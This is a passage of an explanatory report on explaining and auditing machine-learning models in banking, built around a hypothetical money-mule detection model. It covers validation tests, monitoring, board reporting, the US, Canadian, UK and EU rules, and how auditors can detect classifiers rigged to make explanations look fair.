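In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. Those who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were right 7.2 percentage points more often than those who saw its standard answer (95 per cent confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). But asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its diagnoses. It got 16 of the 20 cases right with that prompt and 15 with the standard one, so the radiologists who saw explanations also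 had slightly better advice. A cleaner test would have kept the diagnoses the same and varied only the explanations.

These results are consistent with each other if an explanation helps only when the reader can check it against something else, as a radiologist can check a claim against a scan, and when it contains something the reader hadn't already noticed. The rationales on subjective criteria couldn't be checked this way, and the fraud analysts' lists of inputs probably contained nothing they hadn't noticed. This is only a hypothesis, because none of these experiments set out to test it. If it is right, "€4,200 from six new payers", with a link to the payments, should help an investigator more than "activity consistent with a mule account".

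The time an explanation adds varies greatly with its format. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people made a decision, saw the AI's suggestion and then decided again. Compared with no explanation, highlighting the important features made the second decision take 1.9 times as long, a bar chart 3.2 times and a text 4.0 times. OCBC's analysts said text was quicker for them than a chart, but nobody compared how long they took with an explanation and with the score alone. People also spent about half as long on the second decision when the AI agreed with them, so an investigator who already suspects the student may hardly read the reasons.

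Results other than accuracy also matter. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), participants made parole decisions with about 60 per cent accuracy whether they worked alone, with an AI, or with an AI and explanations about fairness. But the accuracy gap between the sexes was 24 percentage points when they worked alone, 17 with the AI, and 11 with the AI and explanations. The mule bank should likewise compare its investigators' errors across groups of customers, since an average could hide a change in which customers those errors harm.

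The best measure of an investigator's decisions is what happens afterwards to the people they affect. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial in child protection, where workers decide which reports of possible harm to investigate. Giving workers access to an algorithm's predictions cut children's hospital admissions for injuries by 21 per cent, and the workers did not follow the predictions mechanically. The trial compared access with no access, so it did not test the effect of explanations. It does show that a public agency can run such a test on live cases and measure injuries rather than staff opinions of the tool.

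### What people like and what helps them

Asking staff to rate an explanation is much easier than testing their decisions, and many evaluations do only that. In *Knowledge-Integrated Representation Learning for Crypto Anomaly Detection under Extreme Label Scarcity*, Na, Park and colleagues (2026) showed 24 anti-money-laundering professionals two suspicious cryptocurrency cases, each with a plain list of features and a written account that traced a path through the evidence. The professionals rated the written account higher for trust, clarity and usefulness, and the paper concludes that it is ready for audits. But the professionals made no decisions that could be marked right or wrong. Both cases were also real anomalies, so an explanation that made everything look suspicious would have scored just as well.

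The second fraud experiment shows that analysts' ratings can differ widely from their results. Analysts said they were sure of their decision 24 per cent of the time with the score alone and 36 per cent with LIME, although LIME had the highest regret in the table. They noticed the fake explanations and rated the information on those screens much lower, but their decisions hardly changed.

Preferences can also lead people to turn down explanations that would help them. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as lenders with access to an AI's predictions of default. When their bonuses depended on repayment, they wanted the predictions but avoided the explanations, which could reveal that the AI was penalising women or non-White borrowers. In another experiment, participants received private information that an explanation would have helped them use. This should have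 made them willing to pay more for the explanation, but the amount they would pay fell by 25.6 per cent, according to the D^3 Institute at Harvard. A bank that lets its investigators vote on what the screen shows could therefore lose a useful explanation or keep a useless one.

Ratings are still worth collecting because investigators will ignore a screen they strongly dislike. The bank can use the ratings to find wording that confuses people, but not to determine whether the reasons improve decisions.

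### Justification, training and contestation

Explanations can serve purposes other than improving accuracy. An investigator may need reasons for her file note even if she would have made the same decision without them. New staff may learn from the explanations, and the student can't dispute a suspicion that nobody has described. The bank can test whether explanations provide each of these benefits.

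*Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) offers a usable standard for justification: someone should be able to reconstruct which model outputs, evidence and decision rules contributed to a case's outcome. The bank could give closed files to reviewers who had not worked on them, half from investigators who saw reasons and half from investigators who saw only the score and records. The reviewers would reconstruct each decision, and the bank would compare their versions with its logs. The bank should also plant a false reason in a few archived alerts. If investigators copy it into their notes without opening the records, they are using the explanation to justify decisions they haven't checked.

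To test whether explanations help train investigators, the bank would give one group of new investigators explanations for two months and show another group only the score and eventual outcome of each case. It would then remove the explanations and have both groups decide the same new alerts. If the first group does better on these alerts, its members have learned from the explanations. An advantage that disappears once the explanations are removed means they have come to depend on them.

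Whether the bank's letters help customers contest a hold must be tested on the customers who receive them. The bank could write several versions, assign them at random to customers whose accounts it has put on hold, and measure how many wrongly held customers get their money back and how quickly. It must also count the real mules who get their accounts released, because a letter that helps mules as much as wrongly held customers is no use to the bank. Customer satisfaction would be a poor substitute, since a polite letter that explains nothing might score well.

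Evidence from real disputes is harder to interpret. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) compares the outcomes of 30 challenges to government benefits systems with how much evidence the challengers could see. Challengers with full access succeeded against Australia's Robodebt scheme and Idaho's Medicaid system, while a challenge to Indiana's welfare automation failed with no access. But Californians who had no access to the evidence also got mass lockouts from unemployment benefits reversed. Access was not assigned at random, and courts and inquiries may be more likely to open the files when a case is already strong.

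The test results should determine when the investigator sees the reasons. If the reasons improve her decisions, the software should show them next to the score. If they only help her write the note, the software can hide them until she has looked at the payments and recorded an initial judgment about the student.

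## Explaining the model to validators, risk committees and the board

Tests on archived alerts can show whether reasons help the investigator. Other people in the bank have to decide whether she should get alerts from this model at all, and most of them will never look at the student's account. The validator challenges the model's design. The internal control team checks every month whether the process still works. A risk committee, a smaller group of directors or senior managers, usually goes through the details before the board approves the model's use and accepts its limits.

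Explanations for validators, risk committees and the board all draw on the technical documentation, but the developers wrote it about their own work. Each audience also needs a document that helps it reach a decision.

### The validator's report

US banking agencies call the validator's job "effective challenge". The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies and known as SR 26-2, defines this as critical analysis by experts who are independent enough to stay objective and have enough standing in the organisation to get the model changed. Banks can easily neglect the last requirement. A validator without that standing might find that the model flags too many students but be unable to delay the launch.

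His report should therefore describe the model and record, for each important choice the developers made, which alternative he tried and what happened. The developers trained the mule model on past investigators' labels, so he could retrain a copy on only the cases that the police or another bank had confirmed, and see which customers no longer trigger alerts. He could also build a much simpler model and see how much worse it does. If the difference is tiny, the bank has no good reason to run a model that nobody can interpret.

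An extract from his report might read:

> The recommendation is to approve version 2.3 on two conditions. Version 2.3 caught 1,080 of the 1,400 known mules, while a simpler scoring rule with ten inputs, set to raise the same number of alerts, 2,000, caught 910. First, the developers must correct the labels before the next version, because the model has probably learned past investigators' suspicion of young customers. When the validator retrained the model on independently confirmed cases only, alerts on customers under 25 fell by 18%, but the number of confirmed mules caught fell by only 2%. Second, the developers must add a line showing investigators whether an alert would remain without its link to a reported account, because the screen can make these links look decisive when they are not.

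### When two methods give different reasons

The condition about links comes from tests of the explanation method, which the validator has to check separately from the model. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that such methods are known to be sometimes inaccurate, unstable, misleadingly plausible or wrong outside the cases they were tested on. There is also no universally accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct. They conclude that a single method may not be enough for a complex model, so a validator would normally use at least two.

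The two may then disagree. The bank's screen uses SHAP. A removal test is a simpler method that sets one input to its value on a typical account, reruns the model and records how far the log-odds fall. For the student's alert, with ranks by size regardless of sign, the results might be:

| Reason | SHAP contribution | SHAP rank | Fall after removal | Removal rank | Score after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
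| Sudden rise in inflows | +2.20 | 1 | 2.08 | 2 | 0.44 |
| Money passed on within a day | +1.60 | 2 | 2.25 | 1 | 0.39 |
| Links to reported accounts | +1.10 | 3 | 0.23 | 4 | 0.83 |
| Long-held account | −0.40 | 4 | −0.40 | 3 | 0.90 |

Both results are correct, because the methods measure different things. SHAP averages an input's contribution over every order in which the inputs can be added, while the removal test measures only what an input adds when all the others are already present. The removal test therefore rates the fast outgoing money higher, because it follows a burst of incoming money, and the links much lower, because the account already looks suspicious without them.

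The validator should first rule out an error by checking that both methods ran on the same version of the model with the same reference accounts, and that the SHAP contributions add up to the score. If the two rankings still disagree, he shouldn't average them or pick the one that looks more sensible. He has to decide what claims may appear on the screen.

Both methods rank the inflows and the speed well above everything else, so the screen can show those two reasons, but it shouldn't number them. The links need more care because they connect the student with an account the bank has reported. This is the most damaging item on the list, although the alert would have arrived without it, which is why the validator wants the extra line on the screen.

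One alert proves little about the method, so the validator should run both methods on several hundred archived alerts, count how often they disagree about the top two reasons, and check whether the disagreements cluster in one group, such as new accounts. Before it sees the count, the bank has to decide how much disagreement it will tolerate, because afterwards people can make almost any figure sound acceptable. Even when the methods agree, they can share a flaw, such as testing the model on combinations of inputs that no real account would have.

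### Stability and faithfulness

To test stability, the validator makes a change that shouldn't matter, such as adding €10 to one of the six payments. He recalculates every input that depends on that payment and compares the new explanation with the old one. After a hundred such changes, he can report how often the top two reasons stayed the same.

If the score stays near 0.86 while the main reason switches from the inflows to the phone, the explanation method is unstable. If the score jumps, the problem is in the model. Decision trees have sharp cut-offs, so a difference of a few euros can move an account across one, and a faithful explanation would then have to change too.

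The validator should also run the method twice on the same alert. LIME fits its simple model to randomly altered copies of a case, so it can produce different explanations for the same student. According to research that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite, methods that alter the inputs tend to be less stable than methods that use gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes. The mule bank can't simply switch to gradients if its model consists of decision trees, because a tree's output is constant between cut-offs, which makes the gradient zero.

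Faithfulness is harder to test because nobody can read the real model and see what the right explanation is. The validator can instead run the method on a formula he wrote himself. Suppose the formula starts at log-odds of −3, adds 2 if inflows have surged, adds 1 if the money left within a day, and ignores everything else, including the customer's age. In the reference set, 10 per cent of accounts have the surge and 20 per cent have the quick exit. The average output is then −3 + 0.2 + 0.2 = −2.6.

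For an account with both signs, the formula gives 0. SHAP should credit the surge with 2 × 0.9 = 1.8, the quick exit with 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 and the customer's age with nothing. Added to −2.6, these credits give 0, as they should. If age gets any credit, the developers may have configured the software wrongly, or they may be using a version of SHAP that spreads credit among inputs that tend to occur together, as age and a new account do. That version has legitimate uses, but an investigator who saw "age" on her screen would wrongly believe that the model had used it.

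An explanation method that passes on a three-line formula could still fail on a model made of hundreds of trees. A harder test is to plant a known pattern in the training data for a copy of the real model, then check whether the method finds it. All these tests assume that nobody designed the model to produce innocent-looking explanations, but auditors have to consider that someone might have.

### The monthly monitoring report

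The internal control team takes the validated design as given and looks for signs that the world, or the way people use the model, has changed. The team needs a few figures it can compare from month to month, each with a limit that somebody agreed in advance. Without limits, every bad month will seem to have a good excuse. A report on the mule model might read:

> In October 2026, version 2.3 of the model, with a threshold of 0.80, raised 910 alerts, against about 670 in a normal month. Investigators have decided 780 of them and closed 450 (58%) because the customer was honest, which is above the 50% limit. A sudden rise in inflows was the main reason for 48% of alerts, up from 29%. Most of the extra alerts concern students, and the likely cause is the start of term. The developers will report by 14 November on whether student accounts need a different threshold. Until then, investigators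 will ask students for a tenancy agreement before blocking an account, unless more money is about to leave it.

The share of alerts with each main reason is useful and takes little extra work to produce, because the bank already computes the reasons for its investigators. A jump in one reason suggests where to look, which a rise in total alerts does not. The figure is reliable only if the method passes the stability tests, because a change from 29 to 48 per cent could mean nothing if the method picks its main reason almost at random.

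The share of closed alerts is available quickly but, like OCBC's yield, it depends on investigators' own decisions. The team should therefore also track cases that the police or another bank has decided, even though those results come months later.

*Guideline E-23*, from Canada's banking supervisor, OSFI, lists similar duties, covering thresholds for breaches, changes in how people use a model, version updates to outside components, and contingency plans for when the model fails. It also lists excessive overrides as one reason to retire a model. If investigators keep rejecting the model's alerts, the bank should consider whether they are right before sending them for more training.

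### The paper for the risk committee and the board

Directors have to be able to disagree with the people who present the model. A paper stating that the model "performs strongly" and that validation found "no material issues" gives them nothing to disagree with. A chart of SHAP values for 40 inputs wouldn't help much either. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a theory that people can follow only about seven rules or nodes at once.

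What directors can judge is a trade between benefits and harms, if the paper puts it in terms of customers. The mule bank's paper could fit on one page:

> The board must decide whether the bank may use this model for the next 12 months to alert investigators to possible money mules. In a three-month test, the model found 1,080 of the 1,400 mules the bank knew about, while a simple scoring rule with the same number of alerts found 910. The model also flagged 920 honest customers. A pilot suggests that investigators would block about 40 honest customers a month, most of them for less than two days. Nobody can read the reasons for an alert directly from the model, so a second program estimates them for investigators, and the validator found that it can make some reasons look more important than they are. If the bank has to lift more than 60 blocks in a month because the customers were honest,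 the head of financial crime will switch the model off and return to the old rules.

The simple rule is there so that directors can see they have a choice. They can decide whether catching 170 more mules in three months justifies using a model nobody can read. The limit makes their approval conditional on something they can check later and specifies who has to act.

The risk committee should read the validator's report as well as this page, because someone has to settle the disputes in it before the board votes. If the developers think the labels are good enough and the validator doesn't, directors with an hour for twelve agenda items are unlikely to work out who is right. The committee should tell the board about any dispute it settled in the developers' favour.

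After approval, the board needs regular updates, but not every monthly report. The OCC, which supervises national banks in the United States, published a framework for its examiners in November 2026. Morrison Foerster's law firm summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), lists items that internal reports may cover, including significant changes, exceptions to controls, incidents and compensation for customers. Compensation is easy to forget, but at the mule bank it would show directors how their limit of 60 affected customers.

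### What the US guidance changed

The US agencies issued SR 26-2 on 17 April 2026. It replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 general guidance on model risk, and a 2021 statement on models that banks use to comply with anti-money-laundering rules. SR 26-2 doesn't apply to the mule bank, which is European, but a US bank with the same model would now have to rely on the general guidance in SR 26-2.

SR 26-2 contains very little about explanation. Validators are supposed to judge a model's conceptual soundness, meaning whether its design makes sense. For some models, they can examine the underlying theory. For others, the guidance suggests that "interpretability measures" or comparisons with other models may be more practical. It doesn't define these measures, but they presumably include SHAP. A validator who relied on SHAP alone would have followed the suggestion but might still have missed the problem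 with the links.

The passage on documentation in SR 26-2 is two sentences long. According to the Federal Reserve, adequate documentation helps a bank keep operations going, track recommendations and exceptions, and fix models. Under the 2011 guidance, documentation was supposed to be detailed enough for people unfamiliar with a model to understand how it operates, its limitations and its key assumptions. A bank would be wise to keep that standard. Some of its substance remains elsewhere in SR 26-2, since checking conceptual soundness includes documenting the main design choices, assumptions and data.

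OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the new guidance, also rescinds a 2021 handbook for examiners that was more explicit about explainability and that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues had cited on the subject. If a model's soundness was hard to evaluate, the handbook required someone to determine whether the model's explainability suited its use. SR 26-2 has no equivalent sentence.

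The agencies expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It isn't binding, and they state that they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. The law firm Davis Polk calls this a deliberate change, because examiners had long treated the 2011 text as if it were law. The agencies can still act against a bank that breaks the law or manages its models in an unsafe or unsound way. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reports that examiners were raising AI in routine examinations by June 2026.

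SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions, because they are too new and changing too fast. If a US bank's screen showed an account score from a conventional model and an explanation written by a language model, the guidance would cover only the score. The bank would have to choose its own controls for the language model, which could be more likely than the scoring model to mislead an investigator.

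The agencies promised to ask the public "in the near future" about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), a consultancy's commentary, described the request as still planned on 9 July 2026, and there was no sign of it by early December. The OCC's framework for examiners partly fills the gap. The OCC (2026) uses "super intelligence" as its new name for AI in general but wrote the framework mainly for generative and agentic systems. Morrison Foerster notes that the framework sets no new requirements for banks.

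### Canada and the United Kingdom

Canada's Guideline E-23 takes effect on 1 May 2027. It applies to all federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers, in proportion to their size and risk, and it explicitly covers AI. The regulator, OSFI, added guidance on explainability throughout the final text after firms asked for more during the consultation. Developers must meet explainability requirements that vary with the model's purpose and its effect on customers. A reviewer, who must be independent of the developers, evaluates whether the model is explainable enough for its intended use. When the model goes live, the firm should pass explanations on to "the appropriate stakeholders".

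That last phrase is a small step towards different explanations for different readers, which most rules in this area don't mention. But it doesn't specify what an investigator or a director should get, so the bank would still need something like its matrix.

E-23 also lets a firm approve a model with known weaknesses if the firm has compensating measures in place, or if the model's stakeholders justify using it anyway. The guideline counts developers and users as stakeholders, so the justification could come from the people who most want the model. A risk committee should insist on compensating measures even when stakeholders provide a justification.

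The Prudential Regulation Authority's *SS1/23* (2023) has been in force in the United Kingdom since 17 May 2024. It sets out five principles, covering the identification of models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to limit risk. It applies only to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate their capital requirements, but at those banks it covers every model that informs business decisions. It would therefore cover a mule model at a large bank with that permission but not at a small bank without it, although the student would have the same problem at either.

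The British statement is more specific than SR 26-2 about who is responsible for models. A bank must make a named senior manager responsible for the whole framework, and its audit committee receives reports on how well the framework works for financial reporting. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that the statement treats poor explainability as one source of a model's complexity and expects banks to tell users about a model's merits and limitations. According to Lagan's *Stress-testing models face greater scrutiny under SS1/23*, an amendment in April 2026 brought the models these banks use in stress tests under the same statement.

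### Whether well-performing opaque models deserve a waiver

Risk-based rules require the most explanation for the models that are hardest to explain. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose several ways to address this. Regulators could require firms to set an explainability standard for each use, and developers would have to justify a complex model by comparing it with simpler ones under a range of conditions. If a complex model fell short of the standard but was clearly and significantly better, the regulator could still allow it.

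They attach conditions to this waiver. The shortfall in explainability must be limited, and the regulator should consider how risky the use is. The firm might have to test the model's stability often, monitor its outputs, strengthen its data controls and human oversight, and install circuit breakers that stop the model in extreme situations. Where models determine how much capital a bank must hold, regulators could allow opaque ones for only some types of exposure, or set a stricter minimum on the result.

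The argument for waivers is serious. In the validator's test, the simple rule missed 170 mules that the complex model caught, and each mule may be linked to several fraud victims. The rule also flagged 170 more honest customers. A supervisor who banned the complex model because nobody can read it would harm those victims and customers.

But the performance figures may not deserve that much trust. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote the view that complex models don't always predict better than interpretable ones. Developers who have spent a year tuning a complex model also have little incentive to work hard on the simple one they compare it with. A worse problem at the mule bank is that past investigators supplied most of the labels, so a model could score higher by copying their prejudices more exactly. The validator found the bias against young customers only because he asked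 what the model had learned as well as how often it was right.

The safeguards are also weaker than they look. Human oversight is one, but investigators can do little of it without usable reasons. Stability tests show that a model's answers are consistent, not that they are correct. A circuit breaker works only if mistakes are reported promptly, and the mule bank waited six months to learn which of its test alerts were correct. The condition that the shortfall be limited is also hard to apply without an accepted way to measure it.

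A waiver makes the most sense where results come back quickly from an independent source and mistakes are easy to undo. An opaque model that only decided the order in which investigators read their alerts might qualify, provided they eventually read them all, but one that could cut the student off from rent money shouldn't.

### Models from vendors who withhold details

A bank that buys its model may be unable to carry out many of these checks, because the vendor may treat the code, the training data and even the list of inputs as trade secrets. SR 26-2 acknowledges this but says the bank should still understand the model's design, development data and performance, and keep comparing its outputs with actual outcomes.

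Regulators disagree about what follows when the bank can't get that far. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, Japan's guidelines accept that validation may have to rest on the best available information. The 2011 US guidance had suggested relying more on sensitivity analysis (changing the inputs and watching the output) and on comparisons with other models. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates is much stricter. It considers a third-party model unfit for purpose if the firm doesn't fully understand it. Read literally, this rule would exclude most purchased AI, including anything built on a large language model, but it also gives banks a strong argument in negotiations with vendors.

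US rules on outside suppliers may change again. The agencies proposed new guidance on 11 September 2026 (Federal Reserve, *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026) and extended the comment period in November.

The validator can still test the model without the code if the vendor lets him submit altered accounts and see the scores. He can run removal and stability tests, compare the model with his own ten-input rule, and check the vendor's explanations. If the screen lists links to reported accounts as the reason for a score, but deleting those links doesn't change the score for any of 200 test accounts, the explanation is probably a stock phrase rather than a description of the model.

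Before it signs, the bank should therefore secure the right to submit test accounts, advance notice of every new version, and time to repeat the tests. A vendor can agree to this without revealing any code. If the vendor refuses, the validator should record in his report what he couldn't check, and the risk committee should limit the model to uses where the bank could tolerate errors.

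## Giving auditors and supervisors evidence they can check

Like vendors, the bank has something to protect when an auditor or supervisor asks why the model flagged the student. A reassuring explanation may end the matter, while a worrying one may lead to an order to change the model. The bank can mislead without lying by picking the most flattering of several defensible explanations. Outside auditors and supervisors therefore need the model, the data and a record of what happened so that they can test the bank's account.

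### Explanations between people with opposing interests

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative contexts from adversarial ones. In a cooperative context, such as debugging, the person giving the explanation and the person receiving it both want the most informative one. In an adversarial context, such as a refused loan that the applicant may contest, the lender benefits from an explanation that nobody can challenge. The paper argues that post-hoc methods such as SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals are unsuitable in adversarial contexts.

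People can use an explanation to contest a decision or justify trusting it only if the explanation is true. But a complicated model generally has no single true reason for its output. When SHAP and the removal test ranked the student's reasons differently, the mule bank's validator restricted which claims could appear on the screen. A bank that wanted to impress a supervisor could instead show whichever ranking looked better.

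It could also choose among more than two. Bordt and colleagues applied four methods to one model's income prediction for one person and got clearly different explanations. SHAP gave a lot of weight to the first of twelve inputs, while a counterfactual method called DiCE gave the most to the ninth. On a German credit dataset, they found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each individual.

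The choice of model also affects the explanations. On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest (a model made of many decision trees) made the same prediction in 94 per cent of cases, but their SHAP explanations could differ even when their predictions for a patient matched. A developer with two equally accurate models could therefore pick the one whose explanations look less suspicious.

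Finally, SHAP needs a reference set for comparison. In a simple example with two groups of people, changing the reference set from one group to the whole population moved almost all the credit from one input to another. If the bank in the mule example compared the student only with other students at the start of term, a burst of incoming money would look less unusual and get less of the credit. An auditor would struggle to object, because comparing students with other students sounds reasonable.

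In one of the paper's experiments, the researchers trained a classifier on breast cancer data, where it was 96 per cent accurate, then trained it again on random labels, from which it could learn nothing useful. The SHAP explanations of the two versions were hard to tell apart. A sensible-looking explanation is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned anything, even when it comes from a bank people trust.

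### Models built to deceive

Honest developers could make any of those choices, but researchers have also deliberately built models to fool explanation methods. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, describes experiments by Slack and colleagues on predicting income and reoffending, in which SHAP and LIME consistently made a discriminating model look fair. The deception reduced the model's accuracy very little.

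The trick works because both methods test a model on altered cases, many of which resemble no real person. The rigged model contains a detector for such cases. It applies a harmless rule to the cases it detects and a discriminatory rule to real people, so the explanation mostly describes the harmless rule.

*Rule of Thumb* (2026) reports a test on a rigged model in which SHAP ranked a decoy input first in 87 per cent of explanations and race first in only 4 per cent. The paper's own method ranked race first in 90.5 per cent. This is encouraging, but an auditor shouldn't assume that the new method would also withstand an attack designed against it.

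Someone preparing an explanation can hide an input's importance without changing the model. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) took a model that predicted income and changed only how the explanation represented a person's age. When they used the exact age, SHAP ranked it as the most important input, with a weight of 0.99. When they grouped ages into twelve equal ranges, age fell to fifth place, with a weight of 0.37. Merging certain racial categories could reduce the importance SHAP assigned to race to nearly zero.

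The validator at the mule bank suspects that the model has learned to distrust young customers. If an auditor asked about this, the bank could show a chart that groups customers as "under 50" and "50 and over", which would probably make age look less important than it is. This manipulation would be hard to prove because analysts often group ages.

These laboratory demonstrations show that an auditor can't rule out cheating by looking at the explanations a bank supplies, though none of them involved a bank caught cheating.

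### Testing the model directly

Bordt and colleagues recommend that an examiner ignore the explanations and test the model's decisions. Even to check whether an explanation reflects the model at all, she would have to run cases through the model and look at its decisions. Once she can do that, she can test for discrimination directly, using data she has chosen herself.

They mention two measures she could use. For demographic parity, she would compare the shares of younger and older customers that the model flags. For equal opportunity, she would make the same comparison among honest customers only, none of whom should be flagged. Suppose she takes 50,000 past accounts with no sign of mule activity. The model flags 120 of the 10,000 that belong to customers under 25 (1.2 per cent) and 160 of the other 40,000 (0.4 per cent). An honest customer under 25 is then three times as likely to be flagged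 as an older one, however a chart groups the ages.

This does not prove that the model treats young people unfairly, because they may also have newer accounts. The examiner should repeat the comparison among accounts of similar age and activity. The test is hard to evade if she uses real accounts, because a model that behaves well only on artificial cases will still discriminate against real customers, and this will be visible in their scores.

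With this kind of access, according to the paper, the explanations are "useless". That is too strong for the bank in the mule example, where the investigator read an explanation before deciding what to do about the student. A misleading explanation can lead her to block an honest customer even if the model is fair. The auditor should ignore the explanations when testing the model for discrimination, then test them separately.

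Bordt and colleagues also consider an examiner with full access, including to the source code and training data. She could retrain the model, try other settings and find out whether the developers had tampered with the explanation software. She still couldn't determine which of two reasonable explanations was correct. Where society isn't willing to leave that much discretion to the company, Bordt and colleagues recommend models that people can read directly. They acknowledge that they knew of no research on whether such models resist manipulation.

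### Reconstructing the alert eight months later

Tests on many accounts can show how the model behaves in general, but to find out whether the bank treated one customer properly, an auditor has to reconstruct what happened. Suppose the 0.86 alert arrived on Monday 5 October, and an auditor draws it at random from the archive the following June. Because the auditor selects the alert, the bank cannot prepare a good example.

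| What the auditor looks for | What the archive contains |
|---|---|
| Model version | Version 2.3, with a fingerprint of the model file |
| Stored inputs | The values the model received that morning, including the €4,200 and the six new payers |
| Explanation shown | The full text of the screen, the SHAP values behind it and the reference accounts |
| Decision | At 10:42 the investigator blocked outgoing payments, citing the six payments and the speed at which the money left |
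| Rule in force | A threshold of 0.80 and the instructions to investigators dated September |

A fingerprint is a short code that software computes from a file's contents. If anybody changes even one character, the file's new fingerprint won't match the original.

The bank has to store the inputs because it can't reliably recreate them. By June the student's account is a year old, and the police may have reported other accounts that used the same phone. The bank has to store the explanation too. The validator had demanded a line about links to reported accounts, and the auditor can see on the saved screen that the developers included it.

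The date of the rule matters just as much. In November, after a rush of alerts about students, the bank told investigators to ask for a tenancy agreement before blocking a student's account. The investigator blocked this account in October, when she had to ask first only if the account was less than 90 days old, and it was four months old. An auditor who used the current instructions would have blamed her for breaking a rule introduced after she acted.

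Before running anything, the auditor can check that the base value and the SHAP contributions in the log add up to the score of 0.86. They do, so the record is internally consistent, but someone could have made up numbers that add up.

The auditor then watches an engineer load version 2.3 of the bank's model and give it the stored inputs. The result is 0.79, which is below the threshold, so there should have been no alert.

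The engineer first suspects a data error, but the inputs are identical to those in the log. A second run also produces 0.79, so chance isn't the cause, and the software libraries are the same as in October. Then the auditor compares the fingerprints. The fingerprint of the file called "2.3" does not match the one in the October log. In January the developers retrained the model, kept the old version number and saved the new file over the old one, so the model that flagged the student no longer exists.

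If the log had contained only a version number, nothing would have looked wrong until the rerun, and the two sides could then have argued for weeks about the cause. The problem also affects more than the student's case, because the bank can't reproduce any alert from before the retraining, including about 2,250 from October to December. Worse, the validator approved the October model, but investigators have since been using the January model, which no one has validated.

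The developers can try to rebuild the lost model from the archived training data and code. They might have got an exact copy if they had also kept the random seed, which is a number that fixes the random choices made during training. The rebuilt model gives the student a score of 0.84 and puts 865 of October's 910 alerts above the threshold. These results make the logged score believable, but the auditor still has to report that the bank can't prove it is correct.

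In their paper for the French supervisor, Dupont and colleagues warned that retraining can make the same inputs lead to different decisions from one version to the next. They recommend archiving every version that a firm has used in production. A model made of decision trees takes up little space, so the mule bank has no good reason to delete old versions.

The model file alone may not be enough for level 4, replication. Even a simple regression relies on several outside software libraries. Reviewing the code of these libraries is difficult if it is open source and impossible if it is closed, according to Dupont and colleagues. The bank should therefore archive the complete software environment with each version. Some of the firms they met also wrote their algorithms in two or three programming languages, a technique engineers use for especially critical software. If the implementations give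 different results, at least one contains a mistake.

The bank controls the archive that holds all this evidence, so a dishonest bank could replace the log as well as the model. Banks can make this harder by giving each new version's fingerprint to their external auditor on the day of release. Anyone who later changed the file would then also have to alter the auditor's copy of the fingerprint to hide the change.

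### What the EU AI Act requires firms to keep and hand over

The Act's rules on records would apply to the bank's credit-scoring model but probably not to the mule model. Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to log events automatically. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, sets out how long providers must keep their records. They must keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service (Article 18), and the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, which must be at least six months unless other law provides otherwise (Article 19).

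In the example, a provider that kept logs for only the six-month minimum would have deleted the October alert in April, two months before the auditor asked about it. Banks may have to keep these logs for more than six months, because Article 19 requires financial institutions to keep them with the records required by financial law, which may have a longer retention period.

The ten-year rule has gaps too. It covers the technical documentation, the quality management records and the declaration of conformity, but it doesn't mention the trained model, so a provider could keep all the documentation for version 2.3 and still overwrite the model itself. The ten years also run from the system's launch, not from each decision. If a bank used the system to turn down a borrower nine years after launch, the provider could throw the documentation away a year later.

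*Article 74* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) makes the financial supervisor the usual enforcement authority for high-risk systems directly connected with a financial institution's services. Providers must give the supervisor full access to the documentation and the training, validation and testing data it needs for its task. Under Article 21, it can also request the logs that the provider controls.

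The source code is harder to get. The authority must make a reasoned request and show that it needs the code to assess whether the system complies with the Act. It must also have exhausted the tests and checks possible with the data and documentation, or found them insufficient. These conditions protect trade secrets, but they delay the inspection that could most directly expose hidden code for detecting artificial cases. An authority that found a model fair on altered accounts but unfair on real ones would have a good reason to request the code.

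Article 74 doesn't expressly mention a right to send test cases to the model, which Bordt and colleagues consider the minimum access. The authority keeps its general powers under EU product law, but a bank would be wise to set up a test connection before any dispute over access arises.

The 2026 amendment, as published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, does not change the wording of Articles 12, 18, 19 and 74. For systems such as credit scoring, the delay to December 2027 covers the duties to keep logs and documentation but not Article 74, which has applied since 2 August 2026. For more than a year, supervisors will therefore be entitled to see files that many providers don't yet have to write. The amendment also gives the Commission's AI Office sole charge of some systems built on general-purpose models, but financial supervisors remain responsible for those of financial institutions.

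### When several firms hold the evidence

The mule bank could reconstruct most of the alert because it had built the model itself. A bank could instead buy scores from a vendor that runs the model on a cloud company's computers, and use a fourth firm's language model to write the text on the screen. The auditor would still go to the bank, which might have only the score and the text.

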